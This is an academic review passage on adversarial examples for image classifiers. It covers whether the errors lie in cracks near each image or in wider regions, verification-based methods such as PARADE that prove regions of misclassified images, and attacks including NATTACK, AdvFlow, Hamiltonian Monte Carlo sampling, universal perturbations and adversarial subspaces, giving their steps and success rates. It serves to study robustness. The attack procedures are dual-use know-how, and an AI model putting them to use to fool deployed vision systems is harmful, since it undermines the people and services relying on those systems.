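Shu and colleagues suggest running several retrained networks together and checking an image further whenever two of them disagree. They point out that this could catch adversarial examples in uncertainty regions but not in transferable regions. It would also raise false alarms. One of their LeNets misclassifies 3.5% of ordinary test images and another misclassifies 1.2%, so the two must disagree on at least 2.3% of these images.

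An attacker who knows about the alarm can also search for an image that fools all the networks, much as OptMargin fools 20 shifted copies of one network. The search will be harder if the networks share few errors.

A follow-up from the same group, Sullivan's dissertation *A Graybox Defense Through Bootstrapping Deep Neural Network*, supervised by Xi, tries to defend networks by randomising their weights. Sullivan first retrained three kinds of network on bootstrap samples, which are new training sets drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed. The resulting weights had nearly the same distribution as weights from training with different random seeds. The defence then randomises some of the weights in a network's first convolutional layers, so one trained network can supply any number of random ensembles. Sullivan reports that these ensembles resisted attacks and stayed accurate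 on clean images. As with other random defences, the hardest test would be an attack that averages its gradients over many random versions of the network.

### Does the boundary run around every image?

Shu and colleagues found errors near every image they studied. They had made a two-dimensional map of 2,000 MNIST images, in which the ten digits form ten clusters with slight overlaps, and had expected a classifier to divide the space between the clusters and leave the area around most images free of errors. From the errors they found, they concluded that a network's boundary runs around each image instead of between the classes. They describe the errors as filling small, low-dimensional "cracks" close to each image.

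But an ordinary boundary between classes can also pass close to every image. A two-dimensional map can't show this because it leaves out nearly all the directions in which the boundary may be near. To show that cracks exist, one would have to follow the errors outwards and find that they soon stop.

The experiments suggest that regions of misclassified images often continue further from the clean image. Adding pixels to a box moves it further from the clean image, and as pixels were added, the attacked network's error rate rose towards 100% for C&W and FGSM. For the aeroplane image, every sample stayed misclassified as the box grew from about 200 values to 2,000. If the regions were narrow cracks, the larger boxes should have reached correctly classified images on the other side. Error rates fell for two of the other MobileNets, which shows that a path can enter a wrong class and leave it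 again, but a single curved boundary could cause that.

The edges of a box mark only the range of values that the attack happened to produce, so errors need not end there. Shu and colleagues accept that the true regions may not be rectangular. The "cracks" also appear low-dimensional because the method fixes every pixel outside the box, but the errors continue when those pixels change slightly.

### Can the errors have zero probability?

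Generalisation error is a model's expected error on new inputs from the same source as its training data. For neural networks, mathematicians have proved upper bounds on this error that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. Shu and colleagues see a conflict between these bounds and the adversarial examples that remain even in networks trained on millions of images. To resolve it, they conjecture that all the uncertainty regions and transferable regions together have zero probability.

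They support the conjecture with a theorem about inputs drawn from a distribution with a probability density. If two classifiers agree everywhere outside 𝓛, a countable collection of regions with fewer dimensions than the input space, then they have exactly the same generalisation error. The chance of drawing a point from 𝓛 is zero, so disagreements there don't affect the average.

The theorem is correct, but it hardly applies to neural networks. Suppose two networks have continuous logits, and at some point one scores 1 strictly highest while the other scores 7 strictly highest. Both keep those top classes throughout a small ball around that point. The ball has positive volume, so it can't fit inside 𝓛. The networks can therefore satisfy the theorem's condition only if they disagree nowhere except at points where the top scores of at least one network tie.

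The 2021 version states that networks trained from different seeds meet the condition. The experiments contradict this even without the continuity argument, because two LeNets that disagree on at least 2.3% of ordinary test images must disagree on a set with positive probability.

The conjecture could still be true of the errors around a particular image if natural images never fall among those errors. A region can have positive volume and zero probability if all the data lie on a thin surface that misses it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) lists such a surface as one case where its theorems do not apply, because the density is then infinite. But Shu and colleagues' proof requires a finite density so that thin sets have zero probability. If natural images lie on a thin surface, that requirement fails, and a low-dimensional region can contain all of them.

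Real photographs contain sensor noise, so it is more plausible that adversarial examples have a very low probability than that they have zero probability. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) models the data as images with Gaussian noise around them and derives a lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example. If the decision boundary were flat and ten standard deviations away from an image, noise would carry the image across it with a probability of about 10^−23, which is far too small to observe.

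That weaker claim has wider support. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) says these regions are known to have low probability and to be contiguous and multidimensional. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that if an idealised model captures every change that preserves the correct label, its adversarial examples must lie in low-density regions. Ordinary networks needn't meet this condition, and Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the data manifold of their spheres.

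Resolving the conflict with the bounds does not require any such conjecture. Generalisation error is an average over natural inputs, not the points near them, so it can be low even if a boundary passes near every image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews theorems in which such closeness becomes almost unavoidable as the number of input values grows. One group of these theorems assumes only that each class fills less than half of the input space and that its images have a bounded density. Another starts from an error region that need only be non-empty.

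### Is the network discontinuous?

Shu and colleagues also conjecture that a network's function is discontinuous at the edges of the adversarial regions, and perhaps inside some of them. They suggest this could undermine the generalisation bounds, whose proofs assume Lipschitz continuity.

The label jumps at the decision boundary, as it does for a linear classifier, but the logits stay continuous. Bounds that rely on Lipschitz continuity apply it to the scores or to a loss computed from them, so a jump in the label doesn't invalidate the proofs. A very steep network could still make such a bound too loose to be useful.

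Shu and colleagues also call for new theory that measures robustness directly, which doesn't depend on either conjecture. One approach is to study the band of inputs within an attack's reach of the boundary. The boundary has zero volume, but the band has positive volume and can contain a large share of the data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses the probability of being susceptible to attack near the boundary. Its proof divides the input space into small cubes and uses the limited complexity of the boundary inside each one. Its classifiers are polynomials fitted separately in small rectangles, so the results don't carry over directly to neural networks.

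## Can one attack be widened into a proven adversarial region?

Proving that a network misclassifies every image in a box requires a calculation that covers the whole box at once, because testing 1,000 of the images leaves the rest unchecked. Neural network verification provides such a calculation. People mostly use it to prove that no image close to a photograph gets a wrong label, but it can also prove that every image in a region gets the same wrong label. PARADE, a method from ETH Zurich, uses verification to turn a few thousand attack results into one large region that provably contains only adversarial examples.

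### Bounding every output at once

The simplest verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which these limits are too wide. Suppose two inputs each range from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the verifier computes a range of −4 to 4, but the sum is just 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The error arises because the verifier treats the two results as independent when both depend on the same inputs, and in a deep network such errors compound.

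Convex relaxation avoids much of this loss by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input. Only the ReLU needs an approximation. If the value u entering a ReLU lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above it, then

λu ≤ max(0, u) ≤ h(u − l)/(h − l)

for any λ between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and h = 3, the upper line has a height of 0.75 at u = 0, where the true output is 0. A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no approximation at all.

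By substituting these lines layer by layer, back to the input, the verifier arrives at a single linear function for the whole network:

L(x) = a·x + b ≤ f_t(x) − f_j(x) for every x in the box.

Here t is the wrong class, j is another class, and L is a lower bound on t's lead over j. L is lowest where each pixel with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each pixel with a negative weight is at its upper limit, so its minimum is easy to find. If that minimum is above zero for every j, the network assigns the label t to every image in the box.

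A value below zero is inconclusive because the bound may be too loose. A complete verifier then splits the problem, for example into the inputs that make a certain ReLU active and those that make it inactive, and bounds each part separately. This always gives an answer eventually, but the number of parts can grow exponentially.

### From attack samples to a proven region

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples*, started from a region around attack results and cut pieces off it with flat surfaces. They fitted those surfaces to sampled points, some adversarial and some not. The later version in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the name PARADE, takes its cuts from the verifier instead. For changes to pixel values, it works as follows:

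1. Collect 5,000 attack results for one image and one wrong label, half from PGD and half from another gradient method, and fit the smallest box around them.
2. Run the verifier on the box. If the lowest value of L is above zero for every rival, stop.
3. Otherwise, call the shortfall e, so that the lowest value is −e. Require the next box to have a lowest value of at least −ce, where c is a number between 0 and 1.
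4. Use linear programming to find the box inside the current one that meets this requirement and has the largest total width, summed over all pixels. Then go back to step 2.

Suppose two pixels each range from 0 to 1 and L(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has a minimum of −1 at (0, 0). If c is 0, L cannot be negative anywhere in the box, and the widest such box raises the first pixel's lower limit to 0.33. If c is 0.65, L can fall as low as −0.65, so the limit only has to rise to 0.12.

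The second choice leaves the proof unfinished but often keeps more of the region in the end. Dimitrov (2022) explains in *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* that the verifier's constraint is usually too strict because the verifier overestimates what the network can output. The overestimate shrinks on a smaller box, so the next run may succeed with less cutting. In one experiment on MNIST, raising c from 0.45 to 0.85 increased the number of proven regions from 25 to 44 out of a possible 46, and the average time from 264 to 871 seconds.

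An optional last stage replaces the box with a polyhedron, a region with flat sides at any angle. It starts again from the first box and adds cuts until the verifier succeeds, shifting each cut so that it removes none of the box already proven. Some cuts fix the sign of a ReLU's input, because cuts based only on the final lead made slow progress after the first few rounds.

### How often it succeeds

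Dimitrov and colleagues tested PARADE on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those the network got wrong. They chose budgets at which the attack only sometimes succeeds, which left between 18 and 25 images per network. Many of these images had more than one possible wrong label, and each pair of an image and a wrong label counts as a separate region. They compared PARADE with uniform shrinking, which narrows the whole starting box evenly until the verifier succeeds.

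| Network | Neurons | L-infinity budget | Regions proven, uniform shrinking | Regions proven, PARADE | Average time, uniform / PARADE | Median images per box, uniform / PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 0.045 | 41 of 53 | 53 of 53 | 272 s / 114 s | 10^24 / 10^121 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.12 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 171 s / 74 s | 10^339 / 10^494 |
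| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.05 | 15 of 29 | 28 of 29 | 1,933 s / 880 s | 10^9 / 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 0.006 | 28 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 238 s / 113 s | 10^360 / 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 479 s / 404 s | 10^380 / 10^573 |

A region counts as proven only if it contains more than 1,000 images. PARADE succeeded on 193 of 194 regions, and uniform shrinking succeeded on 141. However, PARADE could not converge on the fully connected network and the large MNIST network because the verifier's bounds on the starting box were too loose. Dimitrov and colleagues used uniform shrinking to get PARADE started on those two networks, so its results there depend partly on uniform shrinking.

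Polyhedra took longer, up to 5,636 seconds on average for the large MNIST network. They are larger, but by an uncertain amount, because counting the images in a polyhedron is computationally hard. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the median count lies between 10^573, the size of the box inside the polyhedron, and 10^654, the size of the smallest box around it.

They also extended a 2019 method by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher so they could compare it with PARADE. Both methods started from the same boxes on a new fully connected MNIST network, and each took about 200 seconds. PARADE proved all 84 possible regions, with a median size of 10^184 images, while the older method proved 76, with a median of 10^46.

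### Rotations, scaling and other geometric changes

PARADE can also look for ranges of rotation, scaling, shearing, shifting, contrast and brightness that always fool a network. The region then has three or four dimensions, one for each parameter, and the attack samples are random settings of those parameters (15,000 samples for three parameters and 50,000 for four). Across nine combinations of networks and transformations, PARADE proved 356 of 392 regions adversarial. A baseline that divides the starting box into more pieces but never shrinks them proved 33 and took a similar time or longer.

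The largest median count here is at least 10^599 images, for a small CIFAR-10 network and photographs rotated by up to 2.5 degrees, scaled by up to 10% and slightly sheared. The verifier encloses the transformed copies of a photograph in a polyhedron of pixel values, and the count covers all images inside it. Very few of them are transformed copies, since even a million settings for each of the three parameters would give only 10^18. The network mislabels all of the images, but their number is a poor measure of how many geometric changes fool it. The success rate of 356 out of 392 is more informative.

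### What does a count of 10^573 mean?

Assuming the counts refer to ordinary image files with 256 brightness levels, we can compare them with the number of images the attack was allowed to make. A budget of 0.008 is just over two brightness levels, so each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take five levels (the original and two on either side). That gives 5^3,072, or about 10^2,147, images. Values near black or white have fewer options, which lowers the total somewhat. A box of 10^573 images therefore fills about 10^−1,574 of the space within the budget. A finer brightness scale would make that share even smaller.

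A box can also contain 10^573 images with surprisingly little variation among them. This happens if about 1,900 of the 3,072 values can each take two neighbouring levels and the rest stay fixed, and all of the resulting images lie within an L2 distance of 0.17 of one another. A misclassified image with a margin of 0.2 on every side has even more misclassified neighbours, the 2^2,600 (about 10^782) counted earlier, but that count assumes the margin, while PARADE proves that its box is adversarial.

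The tiny share is also misleading, though, because in 3,072 dimensions a box with sides 90% as long as another's fills only 10^−141 of its volume. The average range per dimension is a fairer measure. The median box for the large CIFAR-10 network allows each value a geometric average of 1.5 levels out of five, or about 31% of the permitted range. On the three MNIST networks, the figure is at most 12% to 14%.

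None of these percentages measures how much of the true adversarial region PARADE finds, because many of the other images within the budget may get the correct label. The coverage ratio, used in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), would measure this. It divides the volume of the proven region by the volume of all inputs in the search area that give the chosen output. The second volume is hard to determine. According to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), methods with guarantees still have to estimate coverage by sampling as they run, which can limit them to small problems. Sampling is especially difficult for pixel changes, because random samples from the budget may never land in the adversarial region.

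### Why sampling is not enough

Dimitrov and colleagues also adapted a method by Athalye and colleagues to search, without proving the results, for geometric regions in which at least 90% of sampled images were adversarial. On the large MNIST network, with rotation, scaling and shearing, this search found 24 regions, while PARADE found 44 proven ones. On average, 95.5% of the samples in the 24 regions fooled the network.

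They then looked at the corner of each region closest to the unaltered image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. Fewer than half of the samples were adversarial in 14 of the 24 corners, including nine where none were.

With three parameters, such a corner makes up a thousandth of the region's volume. A region can therefore have a very high average even if its corner contains no adversarial examples, and 1,000 random samples would include about one from the corner. The corner matters despite its small volume because it holds the smallest changes to the image, which an attacker would most like to use. The problem is worse for pixel changes. In a box over 35 pixels, like the smallest that Shu and colleagues sampled in their main experiment, a corner with sides one tenth as long as the box's takes up 10^−35 of the volume.

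A proof covers every input in the region, but it usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that real networks round their results, so the label of an input extremely close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

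### Stronger attacks on randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a network into a smoothed classifier, which labels an input by a vote over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the flat-boundary formula P = Φ(d/σ). With σ at 0.15 and p at 0.9, the radius R is 0.19. If the boundary is flat, R is exactly the distance d to it. In practice p has to come from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

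An adversarial example in a wide region should remain adversarial under this noise more often than one next to the boundary. To test this, Dimitrov and colleagues took the middle of each PARADE box and, where necessary, moved it back within the permitted distance of the original image. They measured each example's strength as a radius of the same kind, computed around the altered image. PARADE's examples were on average about two to six times as strong as the individual attack results used to build the boxes.

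The comparison favours PARADE in three ways. The experiment used the σ that made PARADE's attacks strongest for every method. It also compared PARADE with the average individual attack, although an attacker can make thousands and keep the best. Against the 95th percentile of the individual attacks, PARADE's advantage falls to between 1.6 and 2.7 times. Finally, all the attacks targeted the original network. The natural comparison would be an attack aimed directly at the smoothed classifier. Salman and colleagues had already developed such an attack in 2019, but the experiment did not include one.

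The proof doesn't explain the result, because Gaussian noise can push an image out of any box, and nothing is proven outside the box. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are also denser around their boxes. That would fit the results for OptMargin, the attack designed to keep its adversarial examples away from the decision boundary on all sides.

### One failure, made wider

Every image in a PARADE region gets the same wrong label. The region is also convex, so it can't fully cover a non-convex adversarial region. The method can be run again for other wrong labels, which is how it found 53 regions from 22 images on the fully connected MNIST network, but each run needs its own attack samples and proof. Two separate regions with the same label are harder to handle, because the first box would stretch across the gap between them and later cuts would have to remove much of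 that box. The 2020 paper notes that a network's errors usually form many separate regions, and that finding a polyhedron for each generally takes too much computation.

PARADE also needs the attack. The 2020 paper analyses a simplified case in which the adversarial region is a box with sides of length s inside a unit cube, and the algorithm uses uniformly random samples to decide where to cut. In the worst case, placing a single cut well takes an average of at least 1/s^n samples, where n is the number of dimensions. For s = 1/2 and MNIST's 784 pixels, that bound is about 10^236 samples. Starting from attack results avoids this search, but PARADE then misses whatever the attack misses, as box sampling does.

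*PREMAP* (2024) instead looks for the preimage of an output, meaning all the inputs that produce it. It splits the search area into parts, fits a polyhedron to the preimage in each part, and keeps splitting until the polyhedra together reach a target volume. If the chosen output is a wrong label and the search area is the space within an attack's budget, the polyhedra could describe several adversarial regions at once, which need not be connected. The 2023 preimage paper tested this kind of approach mainly on aircraft and control networks with few inputs, along with one MNIST classifier.

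### Would newer verifiers carry it to larger models?

PARADE's largest network has about 62,000 neurons, and the paper describes ImageNet as out of reach because verifiers at the time could not handle it. Verifiers have improved since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams, and eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines convex relaxation with splitting on graphics processors, and second place went to a tool that a Stony Brook team had built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

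The competition's 2026 test problems included CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The tools can't necessarily prove much about a network just because it was included. For VGG16, they had only 18 problems and six hours in total to solve them, whereas PARADE has to run its verifier repeatedly for each region.

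PARADE couldn't use every verifier unchanged, because its shrinking step needs a linear lower bound that holds over the whole box, not just a yes or no. α-CROWN, the relaxation inside α,β-CROWN, provides such a bound and tightens it by optimizing the slope λ of each ReLU's lower line. The splitting stage of α,β-CROWN gives a separate bound for each part of the problem, so PARADE would need a new way to turn many bounds into one smaller box.

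Tighter bounds should also produce larger regions on networks that PARADE can already handle. In the 2020 paper, Dimitrov and colleagues compared two relaxations on a small network for mortgage data, where they could measure two-dimensional areas exactly. The tighter relaxation increased the median area from 7.3 to 16.5 and the average time from 105 to 396 seconds.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% for very wide networks when they used relaxation without adjustable slopes. On a CIFAR-100 network from the 2024 competition, α-CROWN proved the required property without any splitting, but dividing the weights saved no memory. The weights took up only about 95 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes took up more than four gigabytes, so a verifier for larger models would have to divide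 the slopes.

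## Can one optimisation produce a whole family of adversarial examples?

PARADE starts from 5,000 attack results for each region, and box sampling needs about a hundred. Other methods try to get many adversarial examples from a single optimisation, which can mean three things:

- one search around one image that returns many adversarial examples of it
- one search over many images that returns a change, or a small set of directions, that works for most of them
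- one training run for a network that can then turn any image into an adversarial example.

### One solution and its sideways steps

In a linear classifier, one adversarial example gives a family of others. Any change to an image consists of a part along the shortest path to the boundary and a sideways part perpendicular to it. Only the part along the path affects the score, so for the CIFAR-10 image that lies 0.90 from a flat boundary in L2, every change that goes more than 0.90 along the path succeeds. If a search has gone 0.95 along the path, a budget of 1.74 allows a sideways step of up to √(1.74² − 0.95²) = 1.46 in any of the 3,071 remaining directions.

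Members of this family can look very different. With random sideways steps of full length, the changes that produce any two members typically point about 73 degrees apart. But all the members cross the same flat boundary into the same class, so large pixel distances between them can make the family seem to contain more kinds of failure than it does.

The linear picture is a reasonable first approximation for real networks. Ford and colleagues found that for most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to that of a linear model with the same error rate under noise.

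Curvature can shrink the family. If the boundary bends away from the image with radius R, the wrong-class region bulges toward the image. A sideways step of length s then stays in that region only if the example starts at least about s²/(2R) past the boundary. With R = 5 and an example 0.05 past the boundary, the longest such step is about 0.7, half of what the budget allows. If the boundary instead bends around the image like a bowl, sideways steps lead deeper into the wrong class.

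A random sideways step averages the curvature over all 3,071 directions, so a sharp bend in ten of them has little effect, but slight bends in thousands of them add up. He and colleagues found that moving a low-confidence adversarial example in most random directions returns it to its original class. On a real network, a search therefore has to go some way past the boundary before the points around its result form a family of adversarial examples.

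### Learning a distribution around one image

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, searched for a probability distribution around an image instead of a single point. The attack is black-box and needs only the network's output probabilities. It minimises the average loss

J(μ) = E[f(x′)],

where x′ is a random image from the distribution, μ is the distribution's adjustable centre, and f is a C&W loss that is zero whenever the network misclassifies x′. The search works as follows:

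1. Draw 300 vectors of Gaussian noise, multiply them by σ = 0.1 and add each one to μ.
2. Turn each result z into valid pixel values with ½(tanh(z) + 1), and clip the change to the budget.
3. Query the network on all 300 images and compute their losses.
4. Move μ towards the noise that gave below-average losses and away from the noise that gave above-average ones.
5. Repeat up to 600 times, then draw images from the distribution until one fools the network.

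At these settings a search can take 180,000 queries. It took about 30 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 71 seconds for an ImageNet image, or 48 seconds when a second network predicted a good starting value for μ. After the search, each new candidate requires only one query.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 13 defences. It succeeded on 100% of images against six of them, above 90% against five, and 47.9% and 75.3% against the other two, which both used adversarial training.

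They write that one can draw a virtually infinite number of adversarial examples from the learned distribution, but they don't report what share of draws succeed or how much the successes differ from one another. The noise is wide enough to produce variety between pixels. Its standard deviation on a mid-grey pixel is about 0.05, while a typical budget is 0.031, so at the start of a search more than half of such pixels end up at the upper or lower limit of the budget.

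However, the objective doesn't reward variety. The average loss over the samples can't be lower than the loss of the best single image, so a distribution concentrated on that image can do at least as well as a wide one. Only the fixed σ keeps the samples apart. The distribution also has a single centre, so it is poorly suited to covering two adversarial regions that lie in opposite directions from the original image.

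In *AdvFlow*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) kept this kind of search but replaced the tanh step with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic images. They trained the flow once on clean images. To attack an image, they ran the flow backwards to find the noise vector that produces it, then searched for a distribution of small changes to that vector. The flow makes pixels vary together, roughly as they do in natural images, whereas NATTACK's noise varies each pixel independently before clipping.

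The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The query counts are averages over the images for which every attack in the experiment succeeded.

| Network | Success, NATTACK | Success, AdvFlow | Queries, NATTACK | Queries, AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.4% | 238 | 949 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 39.0% | 41.2% | 875 | 422 |
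| "Fast" adversarial training | 36.9% | 40.2% | 973 | 437 |
| Adversarial training with an added rotation task | 38.0% | 40.7% | 942 | 425 |

AdvFlow's examples were also much harder to detect. One detector was right 95.6% of the time on NATTACK's CIFAR-10 examples but 62.2% of the time on AdvFlow's. So the flow changed what the examples look like, but Dolatabadi and colleagues didn't measure how much the examples for one image differ from each other.

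### Sampling with a chain

A Markov chain Monte Carlo method draws samples by moving randomly from point to point so that, in the long run, it visits each point in proportion to a chosen target probability. The Hamiltonian version uses gradients to move faster. It treats the current point as a puck sliding over a landscape, gives it a random push, follows it for several steps, and then accepts or rejects the point where it ends up.

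Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, adapted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to produce a sequence of adversarial examples in one run. Their algorithm favours images with a high cross-entropy loss J, which corresponds to a target probability proportional to e^J within the perturbation budget. (The paper's derivation has the opposite sign, which would favour correctly classified images.) Since e^J is 1 divided by the probability the network gives the correct class, the chain should visit an image nine times as often when that probability is 0.1 as when it is 0.9.

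This target favours high loss far too weakly in high dimensions. In the linear example with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, e^J is 1.6 at the original image and at most 2.6 anywhere within the budget. But a random change within that budget would have to be about 50 standard deviations from the average to cross the boundary. A chain that sampled accurately from this target would therefore spend almost all its time on correctly classified images. Finding adversarial examples would require a target that rises much more steeply with the loss.

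The published algorithm avoids this problem because it is closer to an ordinary gradient attack than to a sampler. It starts every trajectory with zero rather than random momentum, so the only random step is accepting or rejecting the endpoint. After a rejection, the next trajectory starts from the same place and follows the same path. The resulting sequence is not guaranteed to represent the adversarial examples around an image.

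It works well as an attack. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 100 gradient steps, it fooled VGG16 on 93.3% of images, compared with 83.6% for PGD with momentum. On three other standard networks, it was up to 1.4 percentage points behind PGD with momentum. Each run used two trajectories of 50 steps, so it could return at most two examples. A single trajectory of 100 steps did nearly as well on every network except VGG16, where it fooled the network on 86.8% of images.

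Wang and colleagues came closest to counting successes per run in a test on commercial systems that recognise celebrities. They attacked ten pairs of faces, took five images from each run, and counted a pair as a success only if all five images fooled the system. Eight pairs met this standard on Clarifai, two on AWS and one on Azure.

A two-dimensional plot of 500 examples made from one image illustrates their diversity but doesn't measure it. According to the caption, the attack produced all 500 for a single category, even though it wasn't aiming for a particular one. The sequence may therefore contain many different images but only one kind of error.

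### One change for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes that fool a network on most natural images. A universal perturbation is a change v, no longer than a set limit, that alters a network's label for at least a chosen share of images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes the second condition as

P[label(x + v) ≠ label(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

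where x is a random image and δ is the share of failures the attacker accepts.

The search starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x, if x + v still has the original label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra push that takes it across the boundary. The search adds this push to v and, as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes, projects v back to the permitted length. It keeps going through the images until v changes the labels of enough of them.

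*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that these changes fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more, with lengths at most 4% of the images' own. The survey also reports that about 2,000 training images were enough to find a change that fooled a network at least half the time. One search can thus yield adversarial examples for most images in a large collection, each made with a single addition, but only one example for any particular image.

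Adding up pushes has a weakness, because a push that helps with one image may undo the effect on another. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, instead treated each image as a separate objective and gave each one a weight at every step. They added a penalty that moves weight from images the change already fools to those it doesn't. If s of m images are already fooled, the penalty is

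w₁² + … + w_s² + (1 − w_{s+1} − … − w_m)² / (m − s),

where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. With four images, two of them fooled, equal weights give a penalty of 0.25. It falls to zero when all the weight is on the two remaining images. A second term keeps the search moving in a direction that helps all of them.

*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) gives two geometric explanations for why one direction works for so many images. If the boundary is flat near each image, one change can push many images across it as long as the perpendiculars to the boundary near those images point in similar directions. If the boundary is curved, the perpendiculars can point in different directions, as long as the boundary bends around each image within the same subspace.

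Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from a boundary that curves around it with a radius of 5. A move perpendicular to the shortest path crosses this boundary after a distance of √(2 × 5 × 1 − 1²) = 3, as does the opposite move, but neither would ever cross a flat boundary. If the boundaries near thousands of images curve this way within the same few dimensions, moving in most directions within those dimensions will cross the boundary for most of the images. This would also explain why there are many different universal perturbations.

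### Small subspaces with many adversarial directions

*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) extended the question from a single direction to a subspace. It defines a subspace's fooling rate as the share of images that an attacker can push across the boundary by moving each one at most ε within the subspace. Each image may need a different move. A universal perturbation is the special case of a one-dimensional subspace.

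For a linear classifier, the shortest path to the boundary within a random subspace of k of the n dimensions is typically √(n/k) times as long as the shortest path overall. With a budget of 1.74, the image 0.90 from the boundary therefore needs a random subspace of about 820 dimensions. Larger budgets require fewer dimensions. Dohmatob and colleagues give an example in which each input is made up of n independent Gaussian values and has a typical length of about √n. A random subspace of √n dimensions and a move of length n^(1/4) are enough to change the label of about 68% of the inputs in one of two classes. If n were 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, the subspace would have about 55 dimensions and the move would be 7.4 long, compared with a typical input length of 55. Dohmatob and colleagues also cite SimBA, a black-box attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time on ImageNet while changing as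 few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values.

An attacker who can compute gradients can choose a much better subspace. The method scales the gradients at many images to length 1 and finds the k perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Let s_k be the share of the total variance that these directions hold. For any α below √s_k, the share of images whose gradient lies less than a fraction α within the subspace is at most

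(1 − s_k) / (1 − α²).

For example, if ten directions hold 90% of the variance, then for at least 87% of images, the gradient's projection onto the subspace spanned by those directions is at least half as long as the gradient.

Curvature weakens this guarantee. For a flat boundary, the attack succeeds on every image within αε of the boundary. If the gradient can change as the image moves, the theorem covers only half that distance, and only for budgets up to αβ/L, where β is the gradient's minimum length and L is the fastest rate at which it can change. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because if the wrong class filled only a ball, moves confined to a subspace could miss it however long they were.

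In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) also proved a much stronger result for decision regions of finite size. If inputs are spread evenly over such a region, a single random change about √n times shorter than a typical input moves nearly all of them outside it. This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface.

Natural images don't behave this way. No MNIST image is longer than 28, so if this theorem applied to them, a random change of length 1 would fool a network almost every time. Random noise about eight times that long fooled Szegedy and colleagues' network on 4.3% of images.

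### A dictionary of adversarial directions

An image-specific attack is effective against its target but often transfers poorly, while a universal perturbation succeeds less often. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, combined the two approaches. They learned a set of universal directions together with the coefficients that combine them into a change for each image. In symbols, the change for image x is

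r(x) = c₁(x)·d₁ + … + c_M(x)·d_M,

where the directions d₁ to d_M are the same for every image and only the coefficients c depend on x. To attack a new image, one keeps the directions and searches for M coefficients instead of thousands of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Patracone and colleagues found that the resulting attacks were effective and transferred well between models.

A dictionary also makes it much easier to sample several attacks on one image. Suppose it has ten perpendicular directions, one of which is the shortest path to a flat boundary half the budget away. A random combination within the budget succeeds about 4% of the time. If all 3,072 values in the image can vary freely, a random change within the same budget succeeds less than once in 10^190 tries. With a good dictionary, someone could find hundreds of different attacks by trying a few thousand combinations,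 without further optimisation.

In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) built their set of directions with a greedy algorithm and applied a non-linear projection after combining them. A space learned on one network also worked for others, and the space for a robust network contained the space for a standard one. They take this as evidence that adversarial examples come from the distribution of the data. That is plausible, but networks trained on the same images usually also have similar designs and training methods, which could also explain these results.

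Paiton and colleagues see the large subspaces they measured around CIFAR-10 images as support for this work. But they measured one image at a time, and a dictionary also requires different images to share directions.

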